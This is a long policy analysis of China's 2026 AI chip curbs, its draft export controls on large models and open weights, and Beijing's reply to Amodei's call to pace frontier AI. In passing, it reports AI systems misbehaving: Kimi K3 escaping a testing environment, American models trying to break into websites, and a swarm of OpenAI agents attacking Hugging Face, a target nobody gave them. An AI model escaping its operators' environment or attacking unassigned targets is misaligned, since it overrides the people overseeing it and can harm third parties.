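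The shortage has barely affected companies that build products on existing models. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology firm, told AFP that few of them train their own models, and those that do can manage without the best chips. Their experience suggests that Beijing's adoption targets could remain achievable for some time even if frontier development slowed.

### What Beijing's refusals show

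While officials kept H200s out, the shortage pushed up prices for Chinese developers. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. An H200 is as fast at arithmetic as an H100 and has more memory, so if there really were 600,000 of them in Hong Kong, they could replace about half of the rented computing that Washington is trying to cut off. Beijing could have eased the shortage by issuing import licences, but by late November it had not done so on any significant scale.

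Beijing's curbs on chip purchases are the closest China has come so far to a state limit on the computing power of its own frontier developers. Officials imposed them without a new law, by summoning a supplier, giving companies private instructions and issuing import licences a few at a time. The curbs show that leaders will accept slower progress at Chinese labs for the sake of another goal, and that they can regulate chips as well as chatbots.

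But the curbs were meant to increase Chinese computing power later, and officials designed them to spare frontier training as far as they could. They told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply for H200s to train models, but wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. They also let companies keep most of their allowance abroad, where it could still be useful. Officials worried about losing control of AI would more likely have let companies have chips to serve their customers and restricted the large clusters that train new models.

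The CAC's complaint about back doors does little to change this. The worry seemed reasonable, since American politicians were openly discussing how to track chips. But if officials had believed that Washington could switch off Nvidia's chips, they would hardly have reserved them for training the country's most valuable models. They may have worried about government systems in particular. In restricting companies' purchases, officials seem to have cared less about security than about giving Huawei customers, and perhaps about showing Washington that China would not beg for second-rate chips.

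### Whether scarcity makes restraint likelier

Chinese leaders could see any slowdown now, including a cap on training, as surrender to the United States. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that officials in Beijing publicly insist China has no interest in importing American chips, while analysts privately admit that Chinese AI companies would suffer greatly without them. The analysts also expect that if American politicians slow their own developers, they will force a matching slowdown on China to avoid being accused of handing it a victory.

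The import curbs are a partial counterexample. They slowed Chinese developers, as Washington's hawks wanted, but looked like defiance because Beijing was turning American goods away. How a slowdown looks therefore depends on whether the leadership can present it as its own idea. That would be hard with an openly declared cap, which American executives have requested and Beijing has rejected in public, and easier with a quiet instruction to a handful of companies. The column reports the views of analysts and scholars, who may not know what the Standing Committee thinks.

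There is also a hopeful argument that the shortage makes formal restraint easier. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP on training runs would not yet constrain Chinese developers. If their largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach it in about a year, though the shortage could delay that. Beijing could therefore adopt a ceiling while nobody in China had a reason to oppose it, and it would start to constrain developers later. This seems to be the best opportunity for restraint that the controls create.

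However, this applies only to a limit that no developer has reached. Stopping a training run already under way would set a developer back more than before, because a company that can train only one flagship model a year would lose the whole year's progress. The record is also discouraging, because officials loosened their AI rules the last time they thought China was far behind. Officials who believe that American models will become dangerous first may also see no need to act until that happens.

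The controls also push the state toward domestic chips, which works against restraint because domestic chipmakers need large customers and because their chips are weaker. According to figures Heffernan collects, Huawei's current best chip, the Ascend 950, is roughly half as powerful as an H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Huawei compensates by linking very large numbers of chips, so the state has to build enormous clusters to compete at all, and would then have to justify leaving them idle.

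People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips. Hindustan Times republished the story as *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If V5 succeeds, it will be the first good evidence that Chinese hardware can support training on this scale. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether that hardware can sustain long runs. China's leadership has waited years for this evidence, so it is unlikely to interrupt the training. However, the American rule on rented chips pushes training back to data centres in China, where officials can inspect it.

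Finally, Washington could offer to relax the controls if Beijing restrained frontier AI development. There is no sign that either government has proposed this. Trump allowed the H200 sales after trade negotiations, and in 2025 Beijing won lower tariffs by threatening to cut off rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. If Beijing can get concessions this way, it has less reason to slow its own industry in exchange for them. When the rental rule came out, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

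The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced the rule. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*) but did not mention chips (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Trump talked about selling China the more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years. At earlier summits, the two sides had agreed to improve communication about AI risks and to extend the trade truce until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Chips and AI risk are therefore both on the leaders' agenda, but as separate items.

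Such a trade could undermine itself, since relief would give Chinese developers the means to train the larger models that the deal was supposed to prevent. Washington would do better to offer rented computing than chips, because it can cut off a rental if Beijing breaks its promise but cannot recall chips already installed in a Chinese data centre. The new rule would allow this, since officials decide each licence individually and have published no criteria. They could ask for evidence of safety testing or a limit on the size of training runs. But Beijing would have to accept American conditions on its leading companies, which it has shown no sign of doing.

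### How large a lead would be enough

Some Americans think a larger lead would make slowing possible on both sides. In his September essay calling for a slower pace, Dario Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. He concluded that the lead should be as large as possible, through tighter chip controls and less distillation, so that American developers could slow down safely.

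If American AI development slowed, China's might slow too, without Beijing deciding that it should. ChinaTalk's article on an American slowdown compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind a leader to save effort. They distil American models, copy methods that others have proved and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. If this gives them six months of progress, and American companies hold back new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The article concludes that Washington could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with Beijing.

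Slowing development itself by giving up computing power would reduce the lead more. The 16-fold computing advantage in the Institute for Progress calculation is worth 13 months without distillation. That advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, each is worth a little over three months. American developers that gave up half their computing power would then lose about three months of their lead, which would be tolerable if the lead were 13 months but uncomfortable if it were seven.

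*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) starts from a smaller advantage of nine to one and is also optimistic. It argues that as AI systems do more of the research, more computing provides more researchers and experiments, so an advantage in chips increasingly becomes an advantage in speed. But if this is right, each halving of computing would also cause a delay of more than three months. The paper considers the objection that China could pool its computing while American companies could not. If four American companies split a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only a little over twice as much computing as a pooled Chinese project. Beijing has the authority to order such a project, though pooling chips from different makers, scattered across many sites, would be slow and inefficient.

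Qian replied in December 2026 that no lead will feel large enough. On a trip to Washington, she met people who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down and asked them how big it had to be. Nobody had a clear answer, and she thinks the implicit one is "the larger, the better". She believes the obstacle is psychological, because people who fear losing a race seize on any evidence of Chinese strength, even in areas that have little to do with frontier models.

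She examines several such worries and finds that none would matter much during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite concern about such researchers going home. China produces about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips. China's data would give it little advantage because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and developers in both countries train mostly on the same, largely Western, internet. She warns that the need to get ahead first will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

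Qian is persuasive about the lack of a stopping point, but her evidence is a set of conversations and a reading of public debate, which can't show that no lead would ever be enough. The American developers that backed a slowdown in 2026 had a lead of well under a year when they did. The Trump administration was not persuaded, but its critics in Congress may be, especially if voters care more about jobs and accidents than about China.

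Washington has never told Chinese leaders how far behind they would have to be for it to stop tightening chip controls. To them, a policy of keeping the lead "as large as possible" looks like a promise of permanent controls, and a government that expects those will put more money into its own chips. Tighter controls might give American companies enough of a lead to slow down, and they would slow Chinese companies too, but they would give Beijing very little reason to add a limit of its own.

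## The 2026 draft controls on exporting AI models and the future of open weights

In October 2026, a month before Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft is the closest China has come to a legal limit on frontier models. Developers would need permission to send the largest and best models abroad, as judged by training compute, size and rank. Until then, Chinese companies had been free to publish their best models for anyone to download, and the leadership had encouraged them to do so.

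### Why open release suited Beijing

Open release gave the Chinese state several things it wanted, and the state gave up very little in return. DeepSeek's R1 showed that China was closer to the frontier than many of its own officials had probably thought, and developers around the world then built Alibaba's Qwen models into their software. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese models may view China more favorably, and that Qwen's users may send more business to Chinese cloud providers. American companies keep even their older models closed, so China could present itself as the country that shares. Cheap models that anyone can run also undercut the prices of the largest American companies, which must appeal to a government that has spent four years under American chip controls.

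The companies had their own reasons for publishing their models' weights. A start-up finds investors and engineers more easily when its model is widely discussed. A developer short of chips struggles to serve millions of users while it trains its next model, but if it publishes the weights, others can run the model on their own hardware. ChinaTalk points out that the companies lost revenue by publishing.

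Most of these gains go to a country that is catching up. A developer seven months behind gives its strongest rivals little by publishing its weights. If Chinese models led the world in some field, publishing them would give everyone, including American laboratories, the same capabilities. Official support for openness was also vaguer than it sounded. Xi called for "open source and openness" in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, but Webster traces the phrase to the 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters could not have had large language models in mind.

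### How the draft came about

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry maintain a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Prohibited technologies may not be exported, and restricted ones require a licence. The ministries have revised the list regularly since 2001, and in recent years they have mostly added technologies in which China dominates world production, such as those for processing rare earths and making magnets and batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, an English translation from Georgetown University, describes the battery entries of July 2025 as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in those technologies. The list has affected AI since at least August 2020, when the ministries added recommendation algorithms while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American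 business.

Officials consulted the industry before they published the new draft. They reportedly met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026, and MOFCOM's answers to reporters' questions (2026) mention talks with leading companies, research institutes and trade associations. In 2023, by contrast, the CAC published its draft rules on generative AI first and softened them after companies objected. MOFCOM's draft already contained exemptions for the most common ways Chinese AI companies do business abroad, so the bargaining probably took place before publication.

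### What Announcement 48 covers

The two ministries issued the draft on 16 October 2026 as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Of the AI technologies, six would be under an export ban and 17 would need a licence, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) goes through the AI entries one by one. The main ones are:

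| Technology | Proposed rule | What brings it under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Ban | Able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Ban | The developer offers the model as a service |
| High-performance AI agents | Ban | Use in the same highly sensitive systems |
| Systems that check whether content is synthetic, to manage risks from data crossing the border | Ban | Accuracy and recall of at least 95 per cent |
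| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Licence | Performance on specified benchmarks |
| Large models trained on "important data" | Licence | The developer offers the model as a service, with some exceptions |
| Core technology of large models | Licence | Training compute, size or world ranking |
| Agents that plan tasks, use tools or work together | Licence | Performance thresholds |
| Design of certain AI and memory chips | Licence | Type of chip |
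| Technology for linking and scheduling AI chips | Licence | Clusters of more than 10,000 chips |
| Voiceprint recognition, and translation of Chinese and ethnic minority languages | Licence | Performance thresholds |

The ban on malicious code is the AI entry that looks most like a safety rule. It covers AI that writes attack code, adapts it to get past defences and keeps altering it to avoid detection by scanners. Tools that find vulnerabilities would need a licence instead, presumably because defenders also use them. It is less clear how these entries apply to a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that can write an exploit when asked but wasn't designed as an attack tool. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's lawyers advise companies to check what a technology can do as well as what they designed it for, and to ignore what they call it, so a developer with a strong coding model would have reason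 to worry.

Chinese law grades data by how much harm a leak could do to the state, with core data at the top and important data below it. The draft would bar developers from exporting a model trained on core data, even if the data itself stayed in China. A model trained on important data would need an export licence unless the data were lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data. The second exemption would also require that the developer take safety measures, that the model not reproduce the data, and that the data not substantially improve core research in their field. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, 0.1 per cent is 15 billion tokens, or the equivalent of well over 100,000 books. The other conditions would therefore limit this exemption more than the percentage would.

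### When a large model would need a licence

The entry for large models covers their weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for faster training and use. A model comes under it in any one of these cases:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export.

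The annex sets out these three conditions as alternatives, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal, Akin and ChinaTalk all read it this way in their analyses. Some reports instead join the conditions with "and". On that reading, the rule would have covered no Chinese model released by October 2026, because none had reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the criteria are joined by "or", the size threshold matters immediately. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai had none, but each had a model near or above one trillion and could be expected to cross the threshold with its next release. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, would be well above it.

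Total size catches Chinese models that training compute misses because of how developers economise on chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a small part of the network works on any one token. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and about 95 billion active at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

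- With 95 billion active parameters, a developer would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.
- If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about seven trillion tokens would be enough.

A threshold based only on compute would therefore let very large Chinese models through for some time. ChinaTalk notes that developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could avoid the size threshold by staying just under two trillion.

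The ranking condition is the vaguest and could be the broadest. It refers to public evaluations by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, but names none of them. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety performance and training efficiency, and allows other measures. A place in the top ten on any one of these might be enough. A cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone, and a model that refuses dangerous requests unusually well could qualify on safety performance. A developer might therefore need an export licence because its model was among the safest in the world, which would not happen under a rule designed to keep dangerous models in China.

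The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold comes from American practice. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to decide which developers had to report to the government, a 2025 export rule that Washington later withdrew applied it to closed models, and California uses it in SB 53. MOFCOM said it had consulted international practice. But using the same threshold does not mean the Chinese draft has the same purpose as the American rules, and the draft attaches no safety test to it.

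### The same model sent abroad in different ways

MOFCOM's test for large models is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Suppose a Chinese company has a new model with two trillion parameters and a smaller one with one trillion, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose also that neither comes under any of the bans or other entries. Under the draft, the company's position would depend on what it did with them:

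| What the company does | Is it a restricted export? | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights of the two-trillion model | Yes, because of its size | An automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights of the one-trillion model | Only if it ranks in a world top ten | An automatic licence if it does, otherwise nothing |
| Offers the two-trillion model only online, from China | No | Nothing |
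| Runs the two-trillion model on its own cloud abroad | Yes | An automatic licence |
| Gives the two-trillion model's weights to one foreign customer | Yes | An ordinary licence |

The first case matters most for open weights. MOFCOM promises that automatic licences for open-source releases will basically let companies export a technology as soon as they report it. If officials keep that promise, publishing a two-trillion-parameter model would take some paperwork and perhaps a few days. But the company would still have to file with a ministry that can query or delay the filing, so officials who wanted to stop a particular release would already have a procedure for doing it. Akin notes that MOFCOM has not published all the details of these arrangements.

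Whether the one-trillion model needs a licence could depend on timing, because nobody can rank a model in public tests until people outside the company have used it. If the company published the weights on the first day, the model might have no ranking when exported. If it opened the model online first and published the weights a month later, as some developers do, the model could by then be in a top ten and need a licence. The final text may settle this, but the draft gives developers a small reason to publish weights quickly.

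Online access is the easiest route abroad. Foreign customers who query a model hosted in China never hold its weights, so MOFCOM does not treat this as exporting the model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the controls exclude access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software use a model. A company that served only foreigners would not need to file under the 2023 generative AI rules either, since those cover services to the mainland public. It could therefore sell a very capable model to the rest of the world without passing through either system. Foreign developers could also still train their own models on its answers, as American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing with theirs.

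Small versions that run on a phone or laptop are exempt too, though Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that MOFCOM has not defined them precisely. A compressed copy of a two-trillion-parameter model might count as an exempt small version or as an export of the original.

The draft rules exclude technology that is already public. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) says this exclusion covers AI technologies that have entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. It therefore applies to Kimi K3's weights but not to the unpublished code Moonshot used to train the model. ChinaTalk thinks the exclusion encourages companies to release large models quickly, before the rules become final.

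### The registration duty and the Manus sale

One part of Announcement 48 took effect on the day it appeared. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anybody who exports a listed technology must first register on a MOFCOM website. This includes exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), exporters must state who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much it is expected to earn. They have to register when they:

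1. transfer ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
2. license technology in China for use abroad, for example by letting a foreign customer run a model's weights;
3. pass ownership or control of the technology in China to a foreign party;
4. do anything else that MOFCOM specifies.

Companies decide for themselves whether a technology is in the catalogue. Open release may not count as an export, since a developer that publishes weights signs no contract with the people who download them. ChinaTalk noticed that the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing or to sharing code within a corporate group. It found no earlier revision of the catalogue with a similar reporting duty, and concludes that Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license. If so, MOFCOM will learn which companies send which models where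 before the final version, whereas regulators lacked such information before the platform crackdown.

The third trigger seems to be a response to Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents. To reverse that deal after it was signed in December 2025, officials had to use an investment security review led by the NDRC. Under the new rules, a company that held listed agent technology in China would have to register before a foreigner took control of it, and would need a licence once the catalogue is final. ChinaTalk concludes that moving a company's headquarters abroad, as Manus did, would no longer take it out of Beijing's reach.

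Chinese founders who hoped to sell to American companies will have taken the Manus case as a warning. But the case has little to do with harm the technology might cause. The authorities stopped a foreign company from acquiring a Chinese team and its work, and nobody suggested that Meta's ownership made the agents more dangerous.

The comment period closed on 15 November. Shortly afterwards, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, defended the draft and repeated that open-source releases would get "immediate approval upon filing". It announced no changes and no final list. Akin wrote on 20 November that the range of controlled technologies and the activities that companies must register were both unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December, so only the registration duty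 was in force. The ministries took about a year to finish the revision they proposed in December 2022 and about six months to finish the one covering batteries, so the new list may well not be final before spring 2027.

### What the companies did

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within weeks of the announcement, and state media reported that both had been cleared to export their models. This was good publicity for MOFCOM, which had promised that the new system would not hinder exporters. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, complied before it knew how strict the rules would be. Neither case is much evidence of what officials would refuse.

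Other companies changed the models themselves. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Recent models from these companies and Alibaba are weaker at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. Alibaba also released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, so users can no longer download and modify the full version.

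These are the first signs of leading Chinese developers making their models less capable in a dangerous field after a signal from the government. On this reference's scale of restraint, the companies have moved to the fourth level, removing dangerous capabilities, although the draft only requires a licence for export or bans it. A company that wants to sell a model abroad would rather weaken it than argue with MOFCOM about whether the model can attack a power grid. The companies acted before the rule was final, as ByteDance and Tencent did in earlier campaigns.

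The draft was probably not the only cause, however:

- Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 for security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August, two months before the announcement.
- Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, which no developer would want said of its own product.
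- American companies had been restricting their most cyber-capable models for months, so Chinese companies had an example to follow.
- Alibaba earns money from cloud services and had already kept the weights of Qwen3-Max to itself in 2025. It may simply want customers to pay.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave a safety reason that did not involve the government. He told an audience in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". He previously worked at OpenAI, so his view may reflect what researchers believe as much as what officials want.

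How much the reductions achieve depends on how the companies made them. If they only trained a finished model to refuse requests for attack code, anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. Leaving attack techniques out of the training data, or training the model until it loses the skill, is harder to reverse but may also weaken its ordinary programming ability. Outside testers could tell the difference by retraining the published weights and checking whether the model can write attack code again. The loss of general ability seems small so far, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in November. Moonshot would face a much harder choice if removing the ability to write attack code also removed the programming skill its paying customers wanted.

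### Which risks could end open release

Two months before the draft appeared, Webster argued that cyberattacks on Chinese interests were more likely than dissent to make Beijing stop the publication of weights, because the state already polices dissent online. If discontent were widespread enough to overwhelm the police, he added, the Party would be in trouble with or without AI.

The October draft mostly supports what he said. Its most severe AI entries include attack tools, and open release would remain legal. He also described the balance between openness and control as undecided, and the draft leaves it that way by requiring a licence for open release but granting it automatically.

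Webster's argument about dissent is weaker for people outside China. An exile group in Taipei or Washington can run an open model without passing a Chinese identity check, and could use it to write propaganda in Tibetan or Uyghur or to translate leaked documents. The entries on minority-language translation suggest that someone in Beijing has considered such uses, although police also use translation and voiceprint recognition for surveillance, and officials may not want foreigners to study those tools. But material produced abroad still has to get past the same censorship to reach many readers in China, so Webster's conclusion probably holds. Concern about dissent may explain a few entries on the list without being a reason to close the models.

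The cybersecurity case for controls depends on how good Chinese models are at attacks. In July, American and British government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the latest frontier systems, which helps explain why officials let Moonshot publish it. But attackers need only the best model available without safeguards. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, its strongest cyber model of early 2026, to selected organisations. If American companies restrict access to their best systems, a Chinese model several months behind them may be the most useful one a criminal can get. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build exploits, which adds to the risk.

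Kimi K3 also broke out of a testing environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Ding and Anderson. Unlike American models that summer, it did not try to break into other companies' websites. The escape was a small example of what Xi seems to mean by "loss of control", and it involved a model whose weights anyone can download. No public Chinese order followed. The draft's entries on agents cover how many steps an agent can carry out and how often it succeeds, but not whether it escapes the environment its operators put it in.

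An attack on a Chinese hospital, bank or power company that investigators traced to a Chinese open model would probably change Beijing's mind. Officials could then respond quickly by ending automatic licences for open release or moving a group of models to the prohibited list. Neither step could recall weights that people had already copied. An attack using an American model would be less likely to have this effect, because officials could blame Washington.

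### Which motive the draft serves

MOFCOM gives safety as its first reason for the controls. It said that malicious-code tools could reach terrorists or other hostile groups and harm "the common security of humanity", and that controls would help keep AI under human control. The announcement also includes a second safety rule, a ban on exporting techniques that give dangerous microbes new functions or breed them to change their properties. The United States and other governments worry about the same research, and both rules would make sense even if China had no rivals.

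ChinaTalk classes the draft's controls on frontier models, chip design, memory and computing clusters as mainly protecting intellectual property. It classes those on attack tools, training data and minority languages as mainly protecting the state, and places those on agents and detectors of synthetic content in between. Xi connected the two aims in 2020, when he told a study session that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who speak of preventing the outflow of core technologies. Charles Li of the security company TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets.

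MOFCOM's rule for updating the list also fits the aim of protecting a technological lead better than the aim of preventing harm. The ministry promises to remove technologies promptly once they are no longer advanced, but an old attack tool can still do harm. The ranking condition works in the same way, because a model would leave the world top ten as soon as ten better ones appeared, whatever it could help someone to do.

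A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), describes the list as a change in China's position. For years China feared that others would cut off its supplies, and now it has technologies that others want and it can withhold. Beijing would control some of what people make with the chips that Washington controls. The commentary probably overstates the value of Chinese models to Americans, who have better ones. But its argument fits the way Beijing used rare earths to win lower tariffs in 2025, and a licensing system would give Beijing another control to relax or tighten in negotiations.

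The benefits Webster describes best explain the draft's leniency towards open release. Beijing wants the influence that comes with open models and wants to keep the option of ending open release. Protecting an asset would not explain the leniency, because a company that publishes its weights gives them to every competitor at once. Fear of misuse would not explain it either, because a safety regulator would restrict publication, which nobody can reverse, more tightly than a sale to one known customer, and the draft does the opposite.

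The draft controls would not restrict training within China. A company could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the draft's threshold, and use it to write the code for its successor without any obligation to MOFCOM, as long as the core technology stayed in China. The entries on chip design and large clusters protect know-how that China needs for bigger training runs. A developer that depends on foreign users might keep a model under two trillion parameters to avoid the paperwork, but the exemption for online access removes most of the incentive.

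The draft could still help a government that later wanted a cap. Developers would have to track their training compute and parameters, and officials would have a legal definition of a frontier model that they had already discussed with the companies. The government would need to extend the rules to models that never leave the country and put another body in charge, since MOFCOM's authority is over trade.

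## Beijing's answer to the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

The October draft on exports would not restrict AI training inside China. A month before it appeared, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that the whole industry slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. The Chinese foreign ministry and two state newspapers publicly rebuffed him within two days, while other Chinese officials were warning about some of the same dangers.

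### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down, an idea he thought had made little sense in 2023. First, AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and he believed this had greatly sped up progress since the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a target nobody had given them. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

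His plan, published on 12 September, has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
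3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

The plan treated China very differently. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the measures he wanted against Chinese developers, and together they amount to two sets of rules:

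| | Frontier companies in democracies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pace | They agree on one, no larger than the American lead | American curbs slow them first, and governments negotiate limits later |
| Advanced chips | They keep their supply | Washington maintains controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and acts against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad |
| Rivals' models | No new restriction | American companies and officials do more to stop theft and unauthorised distillation |

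Amodei wrote openly that the curbs were meant to set China back enough to "widen America's lead significantly" within three to five years, the period when he expected AI to matter most in geopolitics. He thought a wider lead would leave more room to negotiate. The first agreements with Beijing would be narrow, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a duty to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might follow. He considered a full global pause unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

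Amodei asked Washington to slow China down and left a negotiated limit for later, rather than asking Beijing to slow down on the terms he offered American companies. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his justification that projects tied to the Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies were avoiding, and would be able to dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument weak. He argues that a better model can't build drones without factories and minerals, and points out that Amodei fears AI systems will escape control yet assumes they would obey whichever government was ahead. His objection most relevant to Beijing's reply is that an overwhelming American lead could tempt Chinese leaders to act while they thought they still could.

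American support for the plan was broad but vague. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

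Trump rejected the calls on 14 September. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins," and he called the effort to make his administration slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

### The replies of 13 and 14 September

Global Times, a state-run tabloid, replied first. Its editorial of 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. The editors accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global AI governance. They argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Even the harshest Chinese reply therefore treated loss of control as a real danger.

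The paper's article, which appears as Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. Xiang Ligang, a veteran observer of technology policy, told the paper's reporters that Amodei contradicted himself by saying that pacing needed China's cooperation while seeking to hold China back. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics specialist in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, suggested a commercial motive, saying that technology companies gain in the short term from making AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is.

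China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper, followed on 14 September. Its editors described the support from Altman and Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. They argued that the Americans were turning to software because curbs on chips had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, and compared the proposal to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". But the editorial concluded, as quoted in The Straits Times, that "China and the US should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone", which pointed to talks the two governments had planned for later that month.

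The foreign ministry's answer, on the same day, was the most authoritative and the least detailed. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, and called for open and inclusive development of AI. He did not rule out slowing down. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, but it came from the tabloid's editors. Beijing's response to Amodei came from a spokesman and two newspapers, which left the leadership free to say something different later.

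The timing also made a friendly answer unlikely. Days before the essay appeared, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies used distillation. When the head of one of the affected companies then called for stronger action against distillation, his essay looked to Beijing like part of the same campaign.

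### What officials said about danger in the same days

On 13 September, the day Global Times attacked Amodei, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay in a government outlet. He named six principal risks of AI. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that one was a threat to the security of the political regime, and that the warnings also covered economic and social stability. Chen singled out two American systems, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

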